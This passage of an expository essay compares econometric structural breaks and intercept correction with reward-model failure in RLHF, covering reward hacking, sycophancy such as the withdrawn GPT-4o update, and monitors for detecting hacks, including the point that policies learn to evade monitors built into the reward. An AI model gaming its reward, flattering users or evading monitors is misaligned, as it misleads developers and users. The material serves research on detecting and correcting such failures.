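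Such tests have little power to detect slope breaks, as Hendry's simulations showed, but Rudebusch also found that the fitted coefficients and the responses to shocks differed little between policy rules. However, the experiment left out constants, so it omitted shifts in them, the type of break that harms forecasts most. A central bank that lowers its inflation target causes such a shift in an inflation equation, and Rudebusch acknowledges this as an obvious effect of the kind Lucas described.

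Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from "deep" parameters, such as people's tastes and the available technology, which government policy should not affect. In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested small models of this kind on American data from 1966 to 1997, alongside a backward-looking model that used only past values. They tested for breaks at known changes in Federal Reserve practice and could not reject the stability of the backward-looking model. They did reject the stability of the simplest deep-parameter model, with p-values below one in ten million, and, less strongly, that of a version with more flexible errors.

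In the simplest model, the failure came entirely from shifts in the constants. When Estrella and Fuhrer used the data to select the break date, they also rejected the stability of the backward-looking model, at about the 2% level. They conclude that a sound theory does not guarantee an invariant model, and that economists need to test for invariance in each case.

These results should not reassure developers of reward models much. The Federal Reserve's rules changed within a fairly narrow range, and Rudebusch warns that a model that held up under those changes may not suit a rule outside historical experience. Reinforcement learning routinely leads a policy to produce responses that the reference policy almost never gave. The result on deep parameters also suggests caution about rubrics, because a policy can change how well each explicit criterion tracks quality, even though a list of such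 criteria may look more fundamental than a learned score.

### What a reward model would need

For a reward model, z is a feature of the response, and training moves its mean. Suppose the reference policy cites sources mainly on subjects where it is accurate, so its answers with citations are one point better on average. A reward model that cannot detect factual errors may learn to give citations a one-point bonus. If training then makes the policy add citations regardless of its accuracy on the subject, b is 1 and c is 0, so the added citations raise the score without changing the true reward.

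Super exogeneity would require the best-fitting reward model to be the same for every policy that training might reach. A reward model that scored every possible response correctly would meet this condition, as long as people's preferences stayed the same. The misspecified models that Ackermann and colleagues describe do not meet it, because their best-fitting parameters depend on which responses are common.

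The step-indicator test needs one change before it can apply here. An indicator for the trained policy takes the same value for both responses in a pair that this policy wrote, so it cancels. Developers could instead ask people to compare a response a from the trained policy with a response b from the reference policy, and fit

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) + κ).

κ is zero if the scores are invariant. If the reward model overrates the trained policy's answers by one point, κ is −1, and answers with a predicted win rate of 73% actually win 50% of the time. To find errors in how the reward model ranks the trained policy's own answers against each other, developers would have to multiply the indicator by the score difference or by features such as length, as in the version for slopes.

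### Raters are not Lucas's agents

The comparison with Lucas is imperfect because his criticism, as he stresses, concerns changes in the true structure of the economy, not the gap between that structure and an economist's estimate of it. Firms respond to a tax credit according to how long they expect it to last, so even a perfect model of their past behavior will fail under a new rule. With reward models, the main problem is the gap between the model and the raters' judgments, since a rater who sees two answers has no reason to judge them differently because a different policy wrote them.

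This makes the reward model's problem easier in one respect, because a reward model that stays accurate under every policy can exist, and old comparisons remain valid evidence about the answers they cover. In Lucas's economy, by contrast, forecasts based on data from the old regime can be wrong even for situations that look the same.

Raters may still adapt in some cases. Users who see the same flattering opening every day could tire of it, and those who discover that a chatbot can sound confident when it is wrong could start to distrust confident answers. They would then also judge an old pair of answers differently, and Lucas's argument would apply in full.

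Goodhart's version fits reward models better, because it requires only an incentive to meet the target. The institutions under control in banking had that incentive, and so does a reinforcement learning policy, which is rewarded only for its score. Goodhart adds that the authorities may also want to show that they have met their targets, and so may overlook manipulation. A developer who reports progress by the reward model's score has a similar incentive.

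### Why the errors all point upward

A shift that happens by chance may move the policy's prompts or responses toward ones that the reward model overrates or toward ones it underrates. An optimizer favors the overrated ones. With λ = 1/β as the strength of training and e as the reward model's error, the covariance formula from the previous section gives

d/dλ E[e] = Cov(e, r) = Cov(e, r\*) + Var(e).

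If the errors are unrelated to true reward, the first term on the right is zero and the mean error must rise. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model scores half of them one point too high and half one point too low. Picking responses at random gives a mean error of zero. The optimal policy at β = 1 gives an overrated response 88% of the time, so its mean error is 0.76.

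The rise can start slowly, as it did in the example with quality and length, because a least-squares fit with ample data leaves error and score uncorrelated on the reference policy's responses.

Optimization also finds errors that random changes in the policy would almost always miss. If one response in a million is overrated by 20 points and all other scores are equal, the optimal policy at β = 1 multiplies that response's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and gives it 99.8% of the time. A real training run might never sample the response and so never learn it, but the penalty would not stop a run that did. Developers can at least predict the sign of the error, because a heavily optimized reward model is very likely to score responses too high, whereas an economist can't say whether the next location shift will make forecasts too high or too low.

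### When repeated refitting settles

Refitting the reward model to the new policy's responses changes the scores, which changes the policy again. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt study this kind of loop, in which a model's predictions change the data it is later applied to. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest and so make default more likely.

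Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each round fits the next model to the data that the last one produced:

θ(next) = the θ that minimizes the average loss on D(θ(current)).

A model is performatively stable if this step leaves it unchanged, so that it is the best model for the data it causes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the distance to the stable point by at least the factor

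sensitivity × smoothness / curvature,

provided the factor is below one. Sensitivity measures how far the data move when the parameters change. Smoothness is a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and curvature is how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. If the factor is one or more, the process may never settle. Large neural networks lack the curvature that the proof requires, so the theorem is a guide to the mechanism and not a guarantee for a real reward model.

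The example with quality and length shows both outcomes. Suppose the developer retrains the policy from the reference policy after each refit. If the current slope on length is k, mean length becomes λk, and refitting there gives a new slope of 1 − λk/2. The factor is therefore λ/2.

| Slope on length | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Round 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
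| Round 4 | 0.625 | 0 | −5 |
| Stable value | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

At λ = 1 the slope approaches its stable value. At λ = 2 it alternates between 1 and 0, and at λ = 4 each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the policy swings between answers that are far too long and far too short. A stronger KL penalty stabilizes the loop by lowering the sensitivity. Smaller steps also stabilize it. At λ = 4, a developer who moved only a third of the way from the old slope to the new one would reach the stable value in one round.

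A stable reward model predicts as well as it can on the responses it leads the policy to produce, but those responses need not be good. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under similar conditions, stable models are close to the model with the lowest prediction loss when each model is evaluated on the data that results from using it. Minimizing this loss is still the wrong goal for a reward model, because the model could achieve a low loss by steering the policy toward bland answers that are easy to score, or toward flattery that raters reliably choose.

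## Detecting that a model has broken

Developers have to notice that a reward model has gone wrong before they can repair it. Econometricians look for forecast failure by comparing a model's errors on new data with its errors on the data it was fitted to.

### Errors larger than the past would suggest

The best-known test dates from 1960 and is due to Gregory Chow. It splits the data at a chosen date, estimates the model again with the later data, and compares the errors from the two estimates. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, keep the old estimates instead. For each new forecast they calculate a surprise loss:

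surprise loss = loss on the new forecast − average loss on the data used for fitting.

The loss is usually the squared error. If S is the average surprise loss over n forecasts and σ̂ measures its variability, the test statistic is

t = √n · S / σ̂.

A test statistic above about 1.64 signals a forecast breakdown at the 5% level. The test checks only whether the model still performs as well as its record suggested, so a poor model will pass if it gets no worse. Giacomini and Rossi also correct for overfitting, because a model's errors on the data it was fitted to are somewhat too small.

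Giacomini and Rossi argue that Chow's test can react to a change in the explanatory variables even when the relationship has held, and that their test avoids this by not re-estimating the model. This matters for reward models because policy training deliberately changes the responses they score. Applying their test to American inflation forecasts based on the Phillips curve, which links inflation to unemployment, they found some evidence of a breakdown. They traced it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in the Federal Reserve's behavior.

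Perron and Yamamoto (2018) recommend estimating the model once, on a fixed early sample. If the forecaster keeps re-estimating, data from after the break enter the estimates and shrink the contrast the test relies on. For the same reason, developers should test a reward model on comparisons they have not used to refit it.

Losses can rise even when the model is not at fault. Casini and Perron (2018) point out in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that losses also rise when the economy's shocks become larger, in which case the forecaster may have no reason to abandon the model.

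### Why slope breaks stay hidden

These tests easily detect location shifts after a few outcomes, but Hendry's simulations showed that they seldom detect slope breaks. Hendry and Santos (2008), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, got a similar result when the constants changed as well. Three quarters of the way through each simulated history, the slopes moved by 10 to 40 standard deviations of the noise and the constants by about 100, far more than is likely in a real economy. But both long-run means stayed the same, and Chow's test at the 1% level detected the change in fewer than 13% of 1,000 histories.

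Hendry and Santos then left the slopes alone and changed only the constants, by five standard deviations. This moved the long-run means by about 6 and 16 standard deviations, and the test detected the change almost every time, even when it lasted only one period.

An economist can still find a slope break by estimating the model on a short window of recent data, which reflects only the new relationship. Hendry and Santos recommend this check for anyone who uses a model's responses to shocks in policy advice.

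### One bad error

Soon after a break, the forecaster has few forecast errors from which to detect it. Hendry warns that the latest figures are also the least reliable, so a single large forecast error may reflect only a mistake in the data. Treating that mistake as a location shift can cause systematic errors in later forecasts.

The next error or two may show whether an error came from a bad measurement or a location shift. Suppose a model's slope is 0.5, the economy is at its mean, and the statistical office records the latest figure 4 points too high. The forecast error is then 4. The next forecast starts from the wrong figure and is 2 points too high, so its error is −2, and after that the errors stop. After a location shift, the errors instead keep the same sign.

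Sudden movements in the data are also a poor guide to whether a model has broken. British M1 surged after 1984, but the models that included the interest rate on current accounts did not break. Fitting a linear model to an economy that switches between two regimes can also create the appearance of breaks where none has occurred. Hendry concludes that only recent forecast errors can reveal a change relative to a model.

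A jump in the average score, answer length or KL divergence during training shows that the policy's outputs have changed, but not whether the reward model has broken. Answers may have become longer because the policy has learned to pad them or because it has learned to explain things properly. To tell which, developers need to measure the reward model's errors on recent responses, which requires new human judgments.

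### What developers have to pay for

Unlike forecasters, who get each outcome for free, developers have to pay for labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe human evaluations as costly and noisy, and a run can produce millions of responses.

The labels are also less informative than economic outcomes. A forecaster can subtract the forecast from the outcome and see that the forecast was 2 points too high. People who compare two responses reveal only which is better, so developers can measure how much the reward model's mean error differs between two policies, but not the mean error under either one. Errors that add the same amount to every response's score cancel out of that difference, but they don't affect training.

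A developer could apply Giacomini and Rossi's test directly to the reward model's training loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), on new comparisons, but it is better to check whether the predicted probabilities are right. The loss depends on how close the responses are as well as on how accurate the reward model is. If the model correctly gives one response a 90% chance of winning, the expected loss is 0.33, and if it correctly gives a 60% chance, the expected loss is 0.67. As training makes a policy's answers more alike, the loss on pairs of them can double without any new error, much as larger shocks raise a forecaster's losses.

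### A test based on win rates

The simplest check compares the current policy with the reference policy. For each of n new prompts, the developer draws one response from each. The reward model predicts that the current policy's response a will beat the reference policy's response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), and the average of these probabilities is the predicted win rate p₀. People then judge the pairs in random order, without knowing which policy wrote which response. If they prefer the current policy's response in a share p̂ of the pairs, the test statistic is

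z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

and a value beyond ±1.96 rejects the reward model's prediction at the 5% level. If the true win rate has fallen to p₁, the number of comparisons needed to detect this 80% of the time is about

n = [(1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

For a predicted win rate of 90%, this gives the figures below. The middle column shows how far, in points, the reward model overstates the current policy's lead, assuming the lead is the same in every pair.

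| Human win rate | Overstatement of the lead | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.79 | about 11 |
| 70% | 1.35 | about 24 |
| 80% | 0.81 | about 85 |
| 85% | 0.46 | about 315 |

A developer can therefore detect a serious failure with few comparisons. The formula is only approximate for small samples, but an exact calculation gives a similar answer. If the developer raises an alarm when the reference policy wins at least four of 13 comparisons, the false alarm rate is 3.4%, and the chance of detecting a fall in the optimized policy's win rate to 60% is about 83%.

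The test becomes less sensitive as the current policy improves on the reference policy. If the reward model predicts a win rate of 73% and overstates the current policy's lead in reward by one point, about 31 comparisons will reveal the error. If it predicts 99%, the same error takes about 390 comparisons to reveal, because the current policy wins nearly every comparison either way. Late in training, an earlier version of the policy is a better opponent than the reference policy.

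Hendry's warning about data mistakes also applies here. If the new raters choose the wrong response 10% of the time, a true win rate of 90% will appear as 82%. Mixing in some old pairs of reference-policy responses helps detect such errors. If the win rates on those pairs have also moved toward 50%, the raters are probably the cause.

Repeated checks raise the risk of false alarms. If the reward model is sound and the developer runs an independent test at the 5% level at each of 20 points in training, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Even so, a stricter test is not necessarily better. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) observe in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy* that standard procedures guard mainly against false alarms and so often miss breakdowns in small samples. They take the harm from a missed break into account when choosing the significance level.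 A false alarm requires the developer to collect another batch of comparisons, while a miss can waste the rest of the run. Accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm on each test would reduce the 315 comparisons in the table to about 190.

### Errors among the policy's own answers

A reward model can pass the win-rate test and still push training in the wrong direction. Suppose the current policy gives long and short answers equally often, and every answer from the reference policy has a score and a true reward of 0. The reward model scores long answers 3 and short ones 1, but their true rewards are 1 and 3. The predicted and human win rates are both 84%, the average of 95% and 73%, so the test doesn't detect that the reward model ranks every pair of long and short answers backwards. Further training will favor long answers, and average true reward will fall from 2 toward 1.

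The win rate doesn't detect this because it averages over all the current policy's answers, so the two errors cancel. But training depends on the differences between those answers.

To find such errors, developers need people to compare two responses from the current policy to the same prompt. They can then fit

P(a preferred to b) = σ(s · [r(a) − r(b)]).

If the score differences are right, s is 1. If s is between 0 and 1, the differences are too large, and if it is negative, the reward model tends to rank the worse response higher. In the example, s is −1. Adding the difference in length to the formula would show whether length is responsible for the error, as in the invariance tests that multiply an indicator by a feature. These comparisons serve the same purpose as the economist's short window of recent data.

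The number of comparisons a developer needs depends heavily on which answers are paired. Two random answers from a well-trained policy often have similar scores. If the reward model predicts that the higher-scoring one will win 60% of the time and people are actually indifferent, the developer needs about 190 comparisons to detect the error. If the developer samples many answers to each prompt and compares the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, the predicted win rate might be 90%, and fewer than ten comparisons would usually be enough. Errors on the highest-scoring answers also matter most, because training is about to make those answers more common.

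### Monitors that need few labels or none

Because labels are expensive, researchers have looked for signs of trouble that a program can detect automatically. The KL divergence is the easiest to track, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as inadequate. For example, a policy can adopt a flattering tone while its overall KL divergence changes very little. The survey uses the term reward hacking for behavior that earns a high score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.

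Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead use the reward model's internal representation of each response. They train the model to compress a response into a short list of numbers that keeps only what helps to predict preferences. They measure how far each new response lies from the reference policy's responses in this compressed space, allowing for how much those responses normally vary. A response counts as an outlier if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and they treat a rising share of outliers as the warning sign.

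In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers. But Miao and colleagues did not see this pattern in standard reward models, so developers can't add the monitor to a standard model they already have. Distance from old responses is also a movement in the data, in Hendry's sense, so an excellent answer of a new kind could be an outlier too. And GPT-4 labeled the responses using hacking patterns that researchers already knew about.

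Other monitors examine the policy. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate how the policy's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely. They compress the result and use it to sort the responses into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for an expert, then inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks.

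F1 is high only when a monitor finds most hacks and raises few false alarms. The new method had an F1 of about 80% on logic and coding tasks, compared with about 60% for a rival method. A language model that read the policy's written reasoning scored 40% on logic and 10% on code. The new method became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because its clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. All the tasks had answers that a program could check, so the results may not carry over to learned reward models.

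*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports F1 scores between 0.76 and 1.0 for a monitor that reads the policy's internal activations. The perfect scores all came from models with no reward hacking in their training data. The paper used GPT-4o's judgments as the ground truth.

The simplest approach is to have a language model classify each response as a hack or clean. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. The best had an AUROC of 0.962, meaning it gave a random hack a higher suspicion score than a random clean response about 96% of the time. The two strongest models classified about 93% of examples correctly. The four strongest models that covered all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which the policy used tools over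 many steps. The weakest model wrongly flagged 35% of clean responses.

Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are hacks, and the monitor finds 90% of hacks but wrongly flags 3.5% of clean responses. It will flag 9 hacks and about 35 clean responses. A developer could still use it to choose which responses people should judge.

If developers make a monitor part of the reward, training also rewards the policy for evading it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tries to address this by training one policy to find exploits and an auditor to recognize them from the reward model's internal representations. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious responses. However, the auditor is fitted to the exploits that the first policy found, and a later policy may find others.

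### When the routine measures looked good

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed most of the checks a careful developer would run. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a reward based on users' ratings.

The users who liked the update had tried it in a small A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. This is close to a win-rate test with human judges, and a larger sample would probably have given the same result with more certainty. The users' approval was part of what the reward measured, so the reward and the test had the same fault.

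The few expert testers who had doubts judged the model by OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy, and by their own taste. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. A few complaints, like a single forecast error, may well be noise, but OpenAI could have asked more experts to compare the old and new models on the point that worried the first testers.

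The monitors described above might not have helped either. The main part of Quan and colleagues' benchmark does not include sycophancy, so their accuracy figures do not measure how well language models detect sycophancy in ordinary answers.

OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of the full release, after watching how people used the model. Like a forecaster, it could by then observe outcomes without extra effort, but users had already received the bad answers. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also acknowledged that its evaluations would not catch everything, and that it would still depend on real-world use to spot subtle changes in tone or style.

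## Correcting the intercept of a forecast and of a reward score

Rebuilding a forecasting model after a structural break can take months, and forecasts are due in the meantime. Forecasters therefore often leave the model alone and add a constant to its output, a practice known as intercept correction. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) shows when this improves forecasts and when it makes them worse.

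### Adding back the last error

In the simplest version, the forecaster waits for an outcome, subtracts the model's forecast from it, and adds the difference to the next forecast. Take the earlier example, in which α = −0.5, the noise variance is 1 and the long-run mean moves from 10 to 20. The model's first error after the move is

u = 5 + ε(T+1).

Without a correction, the next error would be 5 + ε(T+2). Adding u to the next forecast leaves an error of

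5 + ε(T+2) − [5 + ε(T+1)] = ε(T+2) − ε(T+1).

The correction removes the bias and reduces the mean squared error from 26 to 2. The error stays above 1 because u contains the noise of period T+1 as well as the effect of the break, and the correction carries that noise into the next forecast. If the mean had not moved, the same correction would have added only noise, raising the mean squared error from 1 to 2.

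In later periods the forecaster must add the uncorrected model's error. The corrected forecasts have errors that average zero, so adding those instead would remove the correction, and the forecasts would miss by 5 again.

To forecast further ahead, the forecaster can add u at every step and let the model carry it forward. The correction averages 5 after one period and 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 after two. These corrections match the uncorrected model's average errors. The noise in u also builds up, so two periods ahead the correction raises the error variance from 1.25 to 3.5.

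### When a correction pays

Let B be the model's bias and σ² the noise variance. The mean squared error one period ahead is B² + σ² without the correction and 2σ² with it, so full correction pays when

B² > σ².

In the example, B² is 25 and σ² is 1. A forecaster can also average the last m errors. If all m came after the break, this cuts the variance of the correction to σ²/m and lowers the threshold for B² to σ²/m. Averaging four errors reduces the mean squared error to 1.25 if the break is at least four periods old. If only one of the four errors came after the break, the correction removes just a quarter of the bias, and the mean squared error is 15.3.

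Adding only a share a of the average error does better than either extreme. The mean squared error is then

(1 − a)² · B² + σ² + a² · σ²/m,

which is lowest at

a = B² / (B² + σ²/m).

With m = 1 and a bias as large as the standard deviation of the noise, the best share is one half. It gives a mean squared error of 1.5σ², whereas full correction and no correction both give 2σ². But the forecaster doesn't know B and must estimate it from only a few recent errors.

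### British wages and prices

Clements and Hendry tested these corrections on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated the model on quarterly data up to the end of 1979 and used it to forecast from then to early 1993. The recession of 1979–81 and the change in government policy may have altered the long-run relation between the three variables. The uncorrected model overpredicted wage growth by about 0.8 percentage points a quarter, when actual growth averaged about 2%.

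They reported the bias and the spread of the errors separately. Combining the two gives the root mean squared error for the level of wages, in percent.

| Quarters ahead | No correction | Last error added | Average of last four errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 |

Adding the last error reduced the bias at every horizon. Twelve quarters ahead, it cut the bias from 8.9% to 3.2% but raised the standard deviation of the errors from 3.7% to 12.2%, so the forecasts became less accurate overall. The four-quarter average was better throughout. For unemployment, which the model forecast only in changes, a constant correction made the errors grow very large, so Clements and Hendry let the correction shrink with the horizon.

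Professional forecasters also adjust their forecasts by judgment. Clements and Hendry (1998), in *A theory of intercept corrections*, cite evidence that these adjustments usually improved accuracy for the main British forecasting groups. The adjustments can include news about future events, so the evidence does not isolate the effect of adding back past errors.

A correction does the most harm when the last error came from a mistake in the data. In the earlier example, where the statistical office records the latest figure 4 points too high, the model's next forecast is 2 points too high. A forecaster who mistakes the 4-point error for a location shift will add 4 points to that forecast, making it 6 points too high, but should have subtracted 2. Hendry concludes that measurement errors and breaks require corrections of opposite sign, and suggests that this conflict may explain many of the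 cases where intercept corrections performed badly.

In his study of British M1, an intercept correction was the least successful of three repairs to the model that had failed after the 1984 Banking Act. When he added an intercept correction to the model with the right interest rate, the correction was statistically insignificant and mainly widened the error bars.

Intercept correction also needs at least one error observed after the break. For shocks whose effects have not yet appeared, *postshock* (Wang and Eck, 2026) provides software that estimates the correction from earlier episodes. It estimates how much each past shock moved its own series and adds a weighted average of these effects to the new forecast. The weights can matter a great deal. In an example for the oil company ConocoPhillips, the uncorrected forecast was 39.1. Weighting five past shocks by their similarity to the new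 one raised it to 39.8, and weighting them equally raised it to 44.7. A developer could similarly correct a reward score using the errors that a reward model made at the same KL divergence in earlier training runs, if those runs were similar enough.

### The same correction for a reward score

To correct a reward model's level, a developer needs its error in points. Suppose the reward model predicts that the current policy will beat the reference policy 90% of the time, and people prefer the current policy only 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate p corresponds to a lead of log(p / (1 − p)) points if the lead is the same in every pair. The predicted lead is log 9 = 2.20, the lead according to people is log 1.5 = 0.41, and the correction is

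2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79 points.

If the leads vary from pair to pair, the developer should estimate the correction by fitting the constant κ from the invariance test described earlier.

The noise in this correction comes from the limited number of human comparisons. With n comparisons and a human win rate of 60%, its variance is about 1 / (0.24 · n). The correction reduces the expected squared error when the square of the reward model's overstatement exceeds this variance. An overstatement of 1.79 points has a square of 3.2, so a handful of comparisons is enough. If the reward model overstates the lead by only 0.2 points, the developer needs more than about 100. The developer can pay for more comparisons rather than wait for more errors to arrive, as forecasters must.

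The correction makes the reported score accurate and can change the decision about when to stop training. Suppose an earlier saved version of the policy (a checkpoint) has a predicted win rate of 80% and a human win rate of 70%, and a later one has the win rates above. The uncorrected scores put the later checkpoint ahead by 0.81 points. Correcting each score separately puts the earlier checkpoint ahead by 0.44 points, so the developer should go back to it.

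The human win rates alone would have been enough to make that choice. A correction is more useful between measurements, when the developer has scores but no new labels, though by then it can be out of date. Applying the earlier checkpoint's correction of 0.54 points to the later checkpoint gives a predicted win rate of 84%, still far above 60%, because the reward model's error grew between the two. Clements and Hendry's constant correction has the same weakness, since it removes the bias only if the intercept has shifted once and the trend has not changed.

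Like any constant, the correction usually cancels in training, so it improves the developer's estimate of the policy but not the policy itself.

### When the constant does affect training

The constant no longer cancels if the algorithm transforms the scores before comparing them. Suppose two responses score 2 and 3 points more than a response from the reference policy, and the algorithm applies the logistic function σ to these leads. The rewards are 0.88 and 0.95, a gap of 0.07. If the developer first subtracts 1.79 from both leads, the rewards become 0.55 and 0.77, a gap of 0.22. The higher-scoring response still gets the higher reward, but the incentive to favor it is three times as large.

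Measuring a score against a reference response creates this effect if the reward is 1 for beating the reference and 0 for losing to it, because a correction to the policy's scores then turns narrow wins into losses. It does not create the effect if the algorithm only subtracts one score from the other.

The level of the reward also matters when a threshold is fixed. If a developer caps the reward at 5, the policy gains nothing by raising the score above 5. Subtracting 1.79 from every score before applying the cap lets the policy raise the original score another 1.79 points before reaching the cap. The constant matters less in an algorithm without a baseline, where it affects only the noise in training.

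Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, train policies on the logistic reward in this example,

reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

where y_ref is a response from the reference policy. The reward is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that y beats y_ref. It lies between 0 and 1, rises fastest when the two responses score the same, and flattens as the policy's lead grows.

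A model with 2 billion parameters was trained using PPO and a weak KL penalty, once on the raw score and once on the logistic reward. Each policy was then compared with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. After a correction for length, the policy trained on the raw score won 0.1% of the time, and the policy trained on the logistic reward won 70.8%. The raw-score policy's answers included strings of impressive technical words that made no sense.

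Two of the alternatives they tested help explain the difference. One subtracted a running mean from the score and divided by a running standard deviation, which corrects the level and the scale. Its policy had a win rate of 0.03%. The other rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest scores seen so far. It used no reference response, and its policy had a win rate of 67.0%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting the reward, although the policies also differed in other ways.

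The logistic reward did much worse when the reference score was not subtracted. Because the level of the raw scores is arbitrary, all the scores for some prompts may lie on the flat part of the curve, where the policy learns little. Subtracting the reference score corrects the intercept separately for each prompt, and one reference response worked about as well as ten.

The logistic function never changes the order of two responses to the same prompt, so it cannot correct a ranking error. It only limits how much the policy gains from one. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplied the odds of the response overrated by 20 points by 485 million. With the logistic reward and a reference response of ordinary quality, that response's reward is 1 instead of 0.5, and its odds rise by a factor of only 1.65. But Fu and colleagues set β, the coefficient on the KL penalty, to 0.005, which would make that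 factor e¹⁰⁰. The penalty and the limit together would therefore not have kept a fully optimized policy from exploiting the error. The improvement more likely came from slower and steadier training. Fu and colleagues stress the stability of the extra model that PPO trains to supply its baseline, and a longer period in which developers can safely stop training.

Later results fit this explanation. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no such extra model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GRPO, the win rate of the policy trained on raw scores fell from about 68% to 52%, while the policy trained on the logistic reward ended near 62%. With a Qwen model, the policy trained on raw scores ended slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. The logistic reward also did little to improve a run's best checkpoint.

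Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted win probabilities tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. A level correction is therefore risky. In the 90% example, subtracting 1.79 points would move the policy's responses from the flat part of the curve back to the steep part. Training would then give more weight to differences between unreliable scores.

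### Corrections that depend on length

To change the direction of training, a correction has to differ between responses to the same prompt. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct for length without any new human labels. They treat a score as the sum of an underlying reward and a bonus b that depends only on the number of characters c in the response:

r(x, y) = underlying reward + b(c).

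They assume that answers of every length are equally good on average and that b changes slowly with length. The average score of answers of about the same length is then roughly b plus a constant, so they subtract that average from each score. The main version estimates the average by regression, with more weight on answers of similar length. Processing 300,000 scored answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

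The correction reduced the average correlation between score and length, ignoring its sign, from 0.29 to 0.02 across 33 reward models on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. A common alternative, which deducts 0.001 points per character, reduced it only to 0.21, because reward models use different scales and a deduction that suits one can be too small or too large for another. Both corrections together raised accuracy by 3.11 percentage points on average, and in the worst case lowered it by about one point. A similar correction for headings, lists and bold text added 1.86 points.

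Training with the calibrated scores also produced better policies. Huang and colleagues used them to choose the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). Compared with using the original scores, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by about 9.5 points for a Llama model and about 7 points for a Gemma model.

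The method removes too much if people value some extra length. In the earlier example with quality and length, the true reward is q + l − 0.25 · l² and the reward model's score is q + l − 0.25. The average score at length l is l − 0.25, so calibration leaves only q. Training then improves quality without changing length.

| λ | True reward, original score | True reward, calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
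| 2 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 8 | −0.25 | 7.75 |

The calibrated score does worse with light training because it removes a real preference for detail, but it avoids the collapse with heavy training. A developer who can't measure true reward should therefore prefer the calibrated score when training will move the policy a long way, as long as length is the main fault. The policy could still exploit any error the developer has not corrected.

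### Correcting with a few human labels

Intercept correction measures the model's error on recent cases, and length calibration varies the correction with the response. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can combine the two. It starts from many predictions and a few human labels:

estimate = average prediction on all cases + average of (label − prediction) on the labeled cases.

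Suppose the reward model predicts a 90% win rate for the policy over 10,000 pairs. On 200 other pairs drawn in the same way, it predicts 88%, but human labels give 60%. The average residual is −28 points, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 28 = 62%. This is higher than the 60% from the labels alone because it adjusts for the labeled pairs being slightly less favorable to the policy than usual. The gain in precision depends on how well the predictions track the labels from pair to pair. If the predictions don't track the labels at all, using them only adds noise.

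Training needs a corrected gradient, not just a corrected average. In Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, an AI judge labels many comparisons and people label a few. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss three times: with the human labels, with the AI labels for those same comparisons, and with the AI labels for the large set. It then takes a step along

g(AI, few) + a · [g(human, few) − g(AI, few)] + b · [g(AI, many) − g(AI, few)].

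If the AI judge overrates long answers, its labels will differ from human labels mainly on pairs whose answers differ in length. The first bracket then changes how the score depends on length, which adding a constant to the score could not do.

Setting a to 1 removes the bias completely, as a full intercept correction does, but the noise in the few human labels then sets a limit on accuracy that no number of AI labels can lower. Frankel and colleagues accept some bias to reduce this noise. When AI labels are plentiful, the best value is

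a = B² / (B² + S/n),

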